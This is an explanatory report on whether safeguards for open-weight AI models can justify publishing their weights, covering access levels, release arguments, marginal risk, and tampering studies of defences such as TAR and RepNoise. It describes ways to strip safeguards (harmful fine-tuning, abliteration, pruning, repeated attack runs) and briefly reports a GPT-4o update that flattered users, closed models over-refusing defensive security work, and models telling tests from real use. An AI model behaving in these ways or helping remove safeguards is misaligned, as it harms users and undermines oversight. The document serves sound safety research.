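# Can Safeguards for Open-Weight AI Models Be Shown to Be Good Enough for Wider Release?

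## What changes when a model's weights are published

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 are closed models, which people use through a service while the weights stay on computers under the company's control. Developers of both kinds add safeguards against misuse, such as getting help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Publishing the weights disables some of these safeguards and makes others easy to remove, and the developer cannot take the model back. This matters more as open-weight models improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks.

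### Weights and source code

A language model's weights are the billions of numbers used in the calculations that produce its text. Training adjusts these numbers until the output is good. The weights store whatever the model has learned about chemistry, French or which requests to decline. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone who has a copy can run the model on their own or rented machines. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their choice.

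Hardware still limits what people can do with published weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, points out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill.

People often call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that places few restrictions on users. Most developers of open-weight models withhold the training code and training data, and some, including Meta, attach restrictive licences. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) uses "fully open" for models whose source code, weights, training data and documentation are all public. With the weights alone, outsiders can test how a model behaves, but they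 cannot look up which documents the developer removed before training.

### Levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access that developers can choose from, ranging from fully closed to fully open. The table follows the same order but includes only the levels that matter most when deciding whether to publish weights.

| Level | What the user can do | What the developer can still do |
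|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers | Send requests; in some arrangements, inspect the model's internals | Pick each tester, watch their use, end the test, change or shelve the model |
| Monitored service | Send requests and read answers, through an app or from other software | Filter requests and answers, check identities, block accounts, patch or withdraw the model |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a version on their own examples, on the provider's machines | Watch training and use, keep filters running, block accounts, withdraw the model |
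| Gated download | Run, study, retrain and copy the model without supervision | Choose who receives the file and on what licence terms |
| Open weights | The same, for anyone | Publish a newer version; ask hosting sites to remove the old one |

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to the model so that they could prepare defences, according to *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a release policy statement from Thinking Machines, an American developer of open-weight models.

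The main advantage of a monitored service is that the developer can react to problems. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic could ban and report accounts that had used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development, because it runs the system those accounts were using. Even so, users of monitored services still find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

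Hosted fine-tuning gives users much more power. Customers of Tinker, Thinking Machines' service, bring their own data and training methods while the weights stay with the host. Thinking Machines claims that this provides most of the benefits of openness. The company has a commercial interest in that claim, but it also concedes that fine-tuning access makes worse misuse possible. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have broken models' safeguards through hosted fine-tuning too, and that providers still lack a reliable way to detect harmful training examples that a customer has disguised. The host can still cut off that customer's access.

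With a gated download, the developer approves each recipient of the model's weights. This hinders casual users, but against a determined attacker it offers protection much closer to that of open weights than to that of a hosted service, because a single leak makes the weights openly available. Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism because recipients can pass the weights on. Stability AI had a related problem in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion. It offered the generator as a hosted model first and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

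Access widens gradually down the table, but the developer's control drops sharply once the weights leave its machines. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the line at publication, after which a developer can no longer update filters, revoke access or shut the system down. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 makes the same distinction. Inc. Russia reports that the company will judge hosting a model separately from publishing its weights.

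### Which safeguards survive release

When a model's weights are published, people can run it without the filters, monitors and account checks that a hosting company would apply, because these service-level safeguards are separate from the weights. A developer can publish a filter with the model, which helps honest users, but anyone running the model themselves can leave the filter off. They can also leave out the labels that a service adds to mark text or images as machine-made. Another company may host the model with its own filters, but users who dislike them can go elsewhere.

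Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the published weights until someone removes it. It leaves the model's dangerous knowledge in place, so an attacker only needs to undo the refusals. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can be enough, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident. An attacker can also use "abliteration", which removes the part of a model's internal activity that produces refusals.

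Most people who want a model without refusals will never have to remove the refusals themselves, because one capable person can do it and upload the result for everyone else. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated". That count doesn't measure harm, because it doesn't show what people do with the models. It does mean that the average user's skill is a poor guide to how long refusal training will hold.

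A safeguard may last longer if the model never learns the harmful material. For example, a developer can filter documents about dangerous viruses out of the training data. Tse and colleagues rank such filtering among the most durable defences now available, and they write that nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. But an attacker can still teach the model the missing material, or give it a textbook and ask questions about the contents. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes the safeguards of any model, so a developer can only hope to make the work burdensome. Experiments can measure how burdensome it is.

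Some protections don't depend on the model. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can catch a dangerous sequence whether the customer used an open model, a closed model or no model.

### Why release is final

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update because it held the only copies. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published in August 2025. Casper and colleagues counted over 3 million downloads of that model a month from Hugging Face. Hosting sites can remove a model, which is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but removal does not affect copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. A corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it, and an attacker who prefers the faulty version has no reason to. Copies also cross borders, which is why *The 2026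 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

A developer can run a model as a service for a year, watch what happens, and then publish the weights, but it cannot withdraw them once they are published. Thinking Machines adds that a model held back today can become less risky as defences around it improve. Waiting therefore keeps the choice open, though it also delays whatever good the release would have done.

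Because published weights can't be recalled, a safeguard also has to work for longer. The file stays the same while attackers invent new methods and computing gets cheaper, so a safeguard that withstands every attack known on release day might fail two years later. However, a later failure may matter less, because stronger models appear and defenders may have repaired the weaknesses that the older model could have helped someone exploit.

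### What openness offers in return

The benefits are substantial, and how much remaining risk is tolerable depends partly on them.

- Privacy: a hospital can run a model on its own machines and keep patients' records there.
- Research: some work on how models function internally needs direct access to the weights.
- Competition: smaller firms can build on a strong model without paying to train one, which loosens the hold of a few large companies.
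- Local adaptation: speakers of minority languages can fine-tune a model that no large developer would have adapted for them.
- Defence: security teams can adapt a model to their own systems and use it without a provider's permission.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026. CBS News reported that closed models blocked the company's attempts to reverse-engineer the attack because their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack, and that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate. In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly because of such defensive uses. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite was at least as likely.

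Some of these benefits do not require publishing the weights, since hosted fine-tuning already allows a lot of local adaptation and some research. But a hosted service cannot offer offline use, privacy from the host, or independence from a company that may change its terms, and the case for publication rests mainly on these benefits.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, in steps in 2019. It announced the model in February but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cites concern that people would use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. The company first published a version 8 percent of the size, then one about a quarter of the size in May, as MIT Technology Review describes, a half-size version in August, and the whole model nine months after the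 announcement. Between steps it wanted to see how people used the smaller versions and to let outsiders study the larger ones. Partners at four institutions studied whether readers believed the text, whether extremists could exploit it, how biased it was and whether software could detect it. By August OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so withholding the model could keep the technology from others only for a limited time. Readers gave the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the half-size version's 6.72, a small enough difference to make OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse but admitted that it could not be aware of all threats. Each step was an irreversible release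 of a different-sized model, whereas Thinking Machines now proposes to widen access to the same model in stages.

### Adequate for what?

A claim that a model's safeguards are adequate means little without a description of the attacker they are meant to stop. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. A safeguard might stop the first two groups but fail against a professional team, which could then publish a copy with the safeguard removed for anyone to use. Zhang finds that developers often describe the assumed attacker vaguely, and proposes stating six attributes before any test: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

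How well a safeguard works also depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Filtering training data may work well where misuse depends on specialised facts, as in parts of biology. It is harder to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. A safety claim also needs a comparison, either with what attackers could already do using existing models and tools or with the same model offered only through a hosted service. The added risk in the first comparison is called marginal risk.

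David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at Mila in Montreal, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, the most a developer can offer is a search that found no danger, and the value of that evidence depends on who searched and how hard they tried. The question for any release is then whether the remaining safeguards are adequate against a stated attacker, for a stated harm, compared with a stated alternative, and who has shown that they are.

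## Arguments that could justify a release, and what each must prove

A developer can defend publishing a model's weights with four arguments. The first is that the model could not do serious harm even after tampering, which means changing the weights or internal activity so that a safeguard stops working. The second is that the safeguards will withstand any likely attacker. The third is that the model adds little to what attackers already have, and the fourth is that society can cope with the resulting misuse. Each argument needs its own kind of evidence, and a finding that refutes one may not affect the others.

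### The model cannot do the harm

If no version of a model can help someone make a nerve agent, it doesn't matter whether its refusals can be removed. But the claim has to cover every version, because attackers may not use the one the developer tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes how other people fine-tune a published model, merge it with other models, compress it or connect it to software tools, producing derivatives that nobody evaluated. A good safety result for the original model is weak evidence about these derivatives.

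The developer therefore has to estimate the most that anyone could get out of the weights. Tse and colleagues explain that a tester who only sends requests and reads answers finds a lower bound on the worst the model could do. A tester who also fine-tunes the model on harmful material, or edits its weights, gets closer to the maximum. Tse and colleagues consider such tests necessary before an open-weight release and want auditors to have full access to the weights and internal activity. They also advise paying particular attention to bottleneck capabilities, the ones that decide whether an attack succeeds. If amateurs usually fail at the laboratory work, for example, the developer learns little from a model's score on a written biology exam.

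One tampered version that does the dangerous task defeats the argument. Failed attempts to make such a version support the argument but can't prove it, because the tester may have lacked skill or time. Leading models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a low score harder to trust. A developer can allow for these errors by requiring a safety margin between the model's measured capability and the level the developer judges unacceptable. Tse and colleagues propose that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a hosted one, but they leave the size of the difference to judgement.

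### The safeguards outlast the attacker

A developer who makes this argument can concede that the model would be dangerous without its safeguards, but claims that removing them takes more resources than a realistic attacker has. To support that claim, the developer needs skilled testers to attack the model with a stated attack budget, meaning the data, computing power, skill and time that the test allows them.

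They also have to try many methods. Besides fine-tuning, Tse and colleagues list pruning (deleting parts of the network), quantisation (storing the weights less precisely), distillation (training a second model to imitate the first), merging and several others. Attackers can pick whichever method works best, so a safeguard that withstands weeks of fine-tuning but fails after an afternoon of pruning delays them by only an afternoon.

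Once someone shares a copy of the model with its safeguards removed, anyone can use it, so the attack budget should match the resources of the best-equipped group willing to share its work rather than those of the typical misuser. The argument fails if any attack within that budget succeeds, or if evidence shows that real attackers have more resources than the developer assumed.

The cost of an attack can also fall after release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking a safeguard costs $80,000 on release day and half as much each year after that, so that it costs $10,000 after three years. A claim that safeguards are durable therefore needs an end date and a reason to think the model will matter less by then.

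### The release adds little to existing risk

The third defence is that the marginal risk is low because attackers can already do as much with existing models, search engines or other tools. This claim fails if people in a trial do better with the new model than with the best existing tools, or if only the new model can complete some dangerous task.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk. It works through two examples, one of which is sexual images made by digitally altering photographs without the subject's consent.

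1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and what resources they have. Here individuals and online groups alter pictures of public figures or of people they know.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and users of one Telegram bot with older face-altering technology had generated over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
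3. Describe the existing defences. Social media companies can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. People can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the tuned model, non-experts can use it far more easily than Photoshop. Several real incidents had already shown the harm.
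5. Ask how easily defences could adapt. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so preventing their spread is generally not feasible. Action against models tailored for the purpose, and against the images themselves, is more practical.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing the old ones.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk in this case. They judged the marginal risk to be low in their other example, automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, there was no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair the flaws first.

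That second result shows why the sixth step matters. It depends on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. It dates from February 2024, before Claude Mythos Preview's discoveries of software flaws. According to Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. The 2024 result therefore can't justify a release now without a new analysis.

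Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. They conclude that these six don't show on their own that open models increase risk, but they don't claim that the studies are wrong. An incomplete study doesn't show that the risk is low either. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework provides no way to weigh benefits against risks or account for the downsides of withholding a model, and that it covers only kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of.

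*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating an increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5 percent rise in shark attack deaths.

### How small additions accumulate

Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than 1 percentage point, compared with the models already available. Ten developers then publish one model each, one after another, and each model adds 0.5 points. Every release passes, yet the attacker's chance has risen by 5 points. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so the limit doesn't cap the total increase. If the regulator had compared every release with the models available before the first one, the third would have failed because it brought the total increase to 1.5 points.

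Writers on risk management call this the "boiling frog" problem, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of it in successive open-weight releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of company policies found that developers did not consistently say which baseline they used. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also reports a mixture of baselines.

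One remedy is to set a ceiling on total risk first and count each added risk against it, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects justifying an open-weight release by comparing it with the developer's previous one. But few developers have a usable ceiling. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every company scored below 25 percent on defining tolerable risk in terms that outsiders could verify.

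There is a good reply to all this. Suppose an eleventh developer has a model no better than the tenth developer's. Measured from the old baseline, it fails by a wide margin, but withholding it protects almost nobody, because an attacker can download the tenth model instead. Nobody can recall the tenth model, so that will still be true next year.

The strength of this reply depends on whether the two models are interchangeable for an attacker. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, identifies three conditions for this. Attackers must know that the other model can help them, they must be able to switch to it easily, and they must gain nothing from using both together. The brief considers the last condition unlikely to hold, because two models can have complementary strengths. The developer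 must also judge the rival's capabilities and safeguards correctly, and it has a commercial incentive to err in its own favour. That is less of a problem when the rival's weights are public, since the developer can download them and run the same tests on both models.

Williams and colleagues also worry that if every company reasons this way, the least responsible one will set the standard. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They compare the situation to that of a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator can truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved him, yet some courts would hold all five liable.

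I think the dispute is partly about who is making the decision.

A developer controls only its own model, so its decision can change only the risk that releasing the model adds. A government can set rules for all developers or pay for better defences, so it has reason to consider the total risk. A developer is wrong to treat a small added risk as proof that the total is tolerable.

The argument also works better for later models than for the first open-weight model with a new dangerous capability, which has no public equal to be compared with. Tse and colleagues scale their scrutiny accordingly, with the most intensive testing for models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter checks for models well below them.

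### Society can absorb the misuse

The remaining argument is that although people will misuse the model, defenders can prevent or recover from enough of the harm. Most of the evidence for this comes from outside AI, such as how quickly hospitals and power companies repair vulnerable software, or what share of DNA suppliers screen their orders and whether they catch disguised test orders. This evidence has to be about defences that already work on release day, because people can start misusing the model before planned ones are ready.

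The argument can fail if those defences have a gap, such as a DNA supplier that doesn't screen orders. Tse and colleagues point out that a model may be acceptable in a well-prepared society but not in a poorly prepared one. Published weights reach both, so a developer can't rely on its own country's defences. Publication also helps defenders, but Tse and colleagues think its effect on overall risk depends on whether defences adapt faster than open models improve and attackers get hold of them.

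An Astral Codex Ten essay offers a version of this argument that relies on defences society doesn't have yet. It argues that governments rarely prepare for a threat but react strongly once it has hurt someone. On this view, AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and the first AI-assisted attack to kill two people would bring a ban. The essay acknowledges that the main weakness of this argument is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody may attempt an attack between those two points.

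Another weakness is that a ban on new releases can't remove the models people already have. Waiting for a warning therefore works only if the warning comes from a weaker model, before anyone publishes one capable of a catastrophe. That is plausible for hacking, because attacks happen every day and people would probably see the damage grow. It is much less certain for rare attacks that could kill many people at once.

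### Joining the arguments in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Operators of nuclear plants and railways write them. The author starts with one overall claim, divides it into narrower claims and supports each with evidence, so that a critic can challenge any step.

For an open-weight model, the overall claim might be that, over the next three years, publication will not raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack by more than a stated amount. The developer would then make a case for each harm and each type of attacker. It might argue that the model cannot help with chemical weapons, that its safeguards and DNA screening together prevent biological misuse, and that an equally good hacking model is already public. If the argument for any one harm fails, the overall claim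 fails.

Two arguments about the same harm can back each other up, but only if they don't fail together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is 1 percent if their errors are independent, but 10 percent if the same mistake would undo both.

This is a serious problem for open-weight models because much of the evidence comes from the same kind of experiment. If a team fine-tunes a model badly, it may conclude from that one weak test that the model is incapable, that its safeguards are durable and that it adds little to older models. Evidence about DNA screening doesn't depend on that test, so it is more useful as a second source of support.

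Tse and colleagues come close to a joined case. They combine the model's capability, the people who might misuse it and the conditions in which they would run it, then compare the result with what society can absorb. A model in their green zone qualifies for full release only if the risk from modified versions is also acceptable. The developer restricts or stages the release of a yellow-zone model and suspends the release of a red-zone model. But they recommend an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each part, which is flexible but makes it harder for an outsider to find the step that went wrong.

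### Claims that nobody can yet measure well

A safety case can't be more reliable than the measurements it uses. Casper and colleagues describe 16 open technical problems in managing open-weight models, in five groups: choosing training data, training models to resist tampering, testing them under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing them after release. These problems affect all four arguments.

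Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities from its training data. Casper and colleagues say that dangerous capabilities might emerge from documents that a filter passed as harmless. A developer who claims that a model lacks dangerous capabilities therefore has to rely on tests of the finished model, but the methods for testing under tampering are also on the list of problems.

The evidence on durable safeguards is uneven. Filtering training data seems to work better for whole fields of science than for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes their results hard to compare.

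Claims about marginal risk and resilience partly depend on what people do with models after release. Researchers have few ways to find this out, because download counts don't show how a model is used, and someone may have modified it several times before misusing it. Better methods of tracing models would help. But the list is deliberately limited to technical safeguards, so even solving all 16 problems would not show how much misuse society can absorb.

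### The value of waiting

When the evidence is this uncertain, a developer can host the model for a while before deciding whether to release the weights. Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3, publishing the full weights only after vetted partners had tested the model and access had widened in steps.

A hypothetical example shows when hosting a model for a year before releasing its weights is worth the delay. Over two years, open weights yield 10 units of benefit a year and monitored hosting yields 6. Releasing the weights of a harmful model does 300 units of harm. If a model is harmful, a year of hosting has an 80 percent chance of revealing it, in which case the developer keeps the model hosted and does not release the weights.

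With a 5 percent chance that the model is harmful, publishing immediately is worth

2 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = 5.

Hosting first yields 6 units in the first year. In the second year, a harmless model earns 10 as open weights. A harmful one earns 6 if the developer has detected the problem, and otherwise earns 10 and costs 300. The total is

6 + 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × [0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (10 − 300)] = 12.8.

If the chance of harm is 0.5 percent, immediate release is worth 18.5 and hosting first is worth 15.7. The two options are worth the same when the chance of harm is about 1.7 percent.

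The estimate that a year of hosting would reveal 80 percent of harmful models is the most doubtful, because a hosted model's filters can hide what it would do without them and a patient attacker can wait for the weights. But at a 5 percent chance of harm, waiting is still better than publishing now if hosting reveals more than about 27 percent of harmful models. If it reveals none, waiting is worth only 1 unit, less than publishing now.

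If a rival publishes an equally capable model, much of the harm may happen even without the release. The table shows two possibilities, both with a 5 percent chance of harm.

| Situation | Publish now | Host for a year first |
|---|---|---|
| No equal model is public | 5 | 12.8 |
| A rival's model leaves only a tenth of the added harm | 18.5 | 15.5 |
| A rival's model leaves only a tenth of the added harm and a tenth of the added benefits | 0.5 | 1.3 |

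If the rival's release removes most of the added harm but none of the added benefits, immediate publication is the better choice. But hospitals and researchers can use the rival's model too, which reduces the added benefits. If harms and benefits shrink in the same proportion, waiting is still better, though less is at stake. The benefits probably shrink proportionally less than the harms, because an attacker needs only one suitable model while customers gain from having several to choose from.

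A rival's expected release is a weaker reason to hurry than one that has already happened, because the rival may delay or publish something less capable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies could each act recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who must produce more of it. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported on models with widely available weights. According to Toh and Jain, the agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended building the capacity to monitor the models and to act as they became more capable.

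People who think supporters of restriction should have to provide the evidence can argue that a ban would deprive hospitals, researchers and small companies of useful models now, in order to prevent harms that may never happen. A ban might also fail. Kapoor and colleagues found real marginal risk in the case of altered sexual images, but still judged it infeasible to stop the models from spreading. The companies that signed the industry letter of July 2026 also opposed a prohibition.

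*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts the burden of proof on the developer. It would allow open weights only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be mitigated, and it argues that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. A later article by the same writers, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, criticises comparison with existing models because that baseline keeps changing. It calls for shared standards, better safeguards and stronger public defences.

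They have a point about the missing evidence. Nobody can monitor most uses of a downloaded model, so misuse could go unrecorded, and a lack of known cases is less reassuring than it would be for a hosted service. The NTIA's position therefore depends on its second half. If nobody builds the monitoring, the evidence that would justify restrictions may never appear, even if misuse is happening. But requiring proof that no modified version could ever be dangerous would rule out almost every capable model. "Credible evidence" has to mean a lower standard than that, though it is hard to say how much lower.

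The example of waiting suggests that the burden of proof should vary with the possible harm. If a harmful release would do 300 units of damage, a developer needs to show that the chance of harm is below about 1.7 percent before immediate publication makes sense. If it would do 30 units, the chance need only be below about 19 percent. Toh and Jain similarly propose narrowing access as capability and potential harm increase, and they want independent bodies rather than developers to assign models to tiers. A model not yet shown to be safe would get the narrowest access in its tier, or a provisional place in the next tier up. They would not allow public weights for the most capable systems, however strong the developer's evidence.

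## Tampering tests of safeguards added after training

Since 2024, researchers have attacked many of the defences that developers can add after a model's main training, to see how long they last. Some of these defences strengthen refusals, and others attempt "unlearning", which means removing knowledge a model already has. The inventors' own tests often gave encouraging results, but most tests by other people did not.

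### How a tampering test works

A tampering test needs five things:

- A protected model, usually an existing open-weight model of modest size to which researchers have added a defence.
- A set of attacks, mostly different kinds of fine-tuning.
- An attack budget, which researchers usually count in training steps. At each step, the attacker's software runs a small batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights slightly.
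- A measure of harmful capability, such as accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects or a score for how fully the model answers harmful requests.
- A measure of ordinary usefulness, such as a general-knowledge exam.

Researchers score the protected model, attack it and score it again. They also need to run the same attacks on an undefended copy, because a defence is only worth having if it makes the attacker's resulting model worse, or the attack more expensive, than it would be without the defence.

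Changing any of the five can reverse the conclusion. A model with random weights would pass every safety test, and only its usefulness score would reveal the problem. An attack that fails after 64 steps may succeed after 3,000. A defence may withstand one kind of fine-tuning but not another, or work on one company's model but not another's. A model that can't pick the right letter in a multiple-choice exam may still explain the answer correctly in a paragraph. Versions of all these problems have appeared in published tests.

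### Training against simulated attacks

Much of the later testing concerns a defence called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed attacking the model over and over during its safety training, so that the final version would resist real attacks. For dangerous knowledge, the method works like this:

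1. Start with a model that already has an ordinary unlearning safeguard. It doesn't have to resist tampering yet.
2. Attack a copy of the model with 64 steps of fine-tuning. This is the inner loop.
3. Measure how safe the attacked copy still is, and calculate which change to its weights would make it safer.
4. Apply that change to the original model, together with a second change that preserves its ordinary abilities.
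5. Go back to step 2. This outer loop runs 750 times.

In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[R(A(θ))] + λ₂ · K(θ).

A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack A, and E is the average over the attacks used in training. R is low when the attacked copy is still safe. K is low when the unattacked model still works well. It is the sum of the model's prediction errors on ordinary text and the squared distance between its internal activity on that text and the activity before this training began. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much R and K count, and the team used 4 and 1 for biology.

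It may not be feasible to calculate exactly how a change to the original model would carry through 64 steps of attack. As an approximation, the team takes the change that would help the attacked copy and applies it directly to the original.

The choice of R made a large difference. When the team tried the obvious option, making the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible, the errors rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack and then fell again, so the attacker recovered. Rewarding the attacked copy for spreading its guesses evenly over the possible next words worked better, and eventually blocked the attacker's progress throughout the simulated attack.

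The team tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, using up to 26 fine-tuning attacks that ran for 500 steps by default. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the hazardous material, but not the material itself. Random guessing scores 25 percent.

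| Subject | WMDP, undefended | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attacks (average) | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

These results were much better than those of earlier methods. RMU, an older unlearning technique, cut the biology score to 31.2 percent, but the same attacks raised it back to an average of 64.9 percent. However, TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss that every honest user would have to accept even if no one attacked the model.

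A version of TAR that protects refusals did less well. After tampering, the model complied with 63.9 percent of harmful requests, compared with 72.5 percent for a model given ordinary refusal training.

Tamirisa and colleagues limited their claim to attackers who fine-tune within a reasonable computing budget, such as 500 steps. They excluded anyone willing to spend a significant share of the model's original training cost, since that person could train a model without safeguards anyway. That exclusion is sensible, but a very wide range of budgets lies between 500 steps and the cost of training from scratch.

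### Repeating the same attack

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested TAR and another defence from 2024, RepNoise, which tries to turn a model's internal activity on harmful material into noise. They used only the kinds of attack that the inventors had said their defences could withstand.

For TAR, they took three of the original attacks on the biology safeguard and ran each one five times, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance details of training. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought the WMDP score back to about 45 percent. In the repeated runs, the highest WMDP score for each attack was above 60 percent, close to the undefended model's score. The original scores were not wrong, since they fell within the range of the new results,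 but that range was wide and each original score was only one draw from it.

RepNoise had the same weakness. Its original tests used the attack examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. When the order was shuffled, the worst of five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one at two of the three training speeds.

An attacker can exploit this kind of luck with little effort. Suppose an attack works one time in five. A researcher who runs it once has an 80 percent chance of recording a success for the defence, but an attacker can keep trying and will need five attempts on average. Making the attack take five times as much effort may be worth something, but it doesn't stop the attack.

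Scores also depended on how the questions were asked and graded. An early version of TAR scored around 25 percent on the biology questions in the standard format. Without any tampering, it scored above 45 percent when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had a person or another model read the full answers. Tamirisa and colleagues' revised version no longer had this problem, but it was too reluctant to answer harmless biology questions.

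Qi and colleagues also doubt that either defence removes knowledge. If a model had lost its knowledge of dangerous biology, training it on other material shouldn't bring that knowledge back. But fine-tuning TAR on data that contained none of the removed material restored most of its score, and 100 harmless examples were enough to undo much of RepNoise's effect. The knowledge was apparently still in the weights, which is a reason to consider data filtering instead.

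Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that the version of TAR examined by Qi and colleagues resisted 28 attacks for up to 5,000 steps. Twenty of those attacks used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same biology data with different settings. The headline result was the mean across all 28, which obscures the attacks that worked. For a later version, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance for hundreds of steps.

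Qi and colleagues object to claims about such defences that are stronger than the tests support, but they acknowledge that the defences may still make attacks harder and that protecting against accidental damage would be useful progress.

### TamperBench

Researchers had tested their defences with different attacks and scores, which made the results hard to compare. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks. Two attacks imitate an ordinary customer who fine-tunes on harmless data, six fine-tune on harmful data, and one alters the model's internal activity while it runs. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a published defence.

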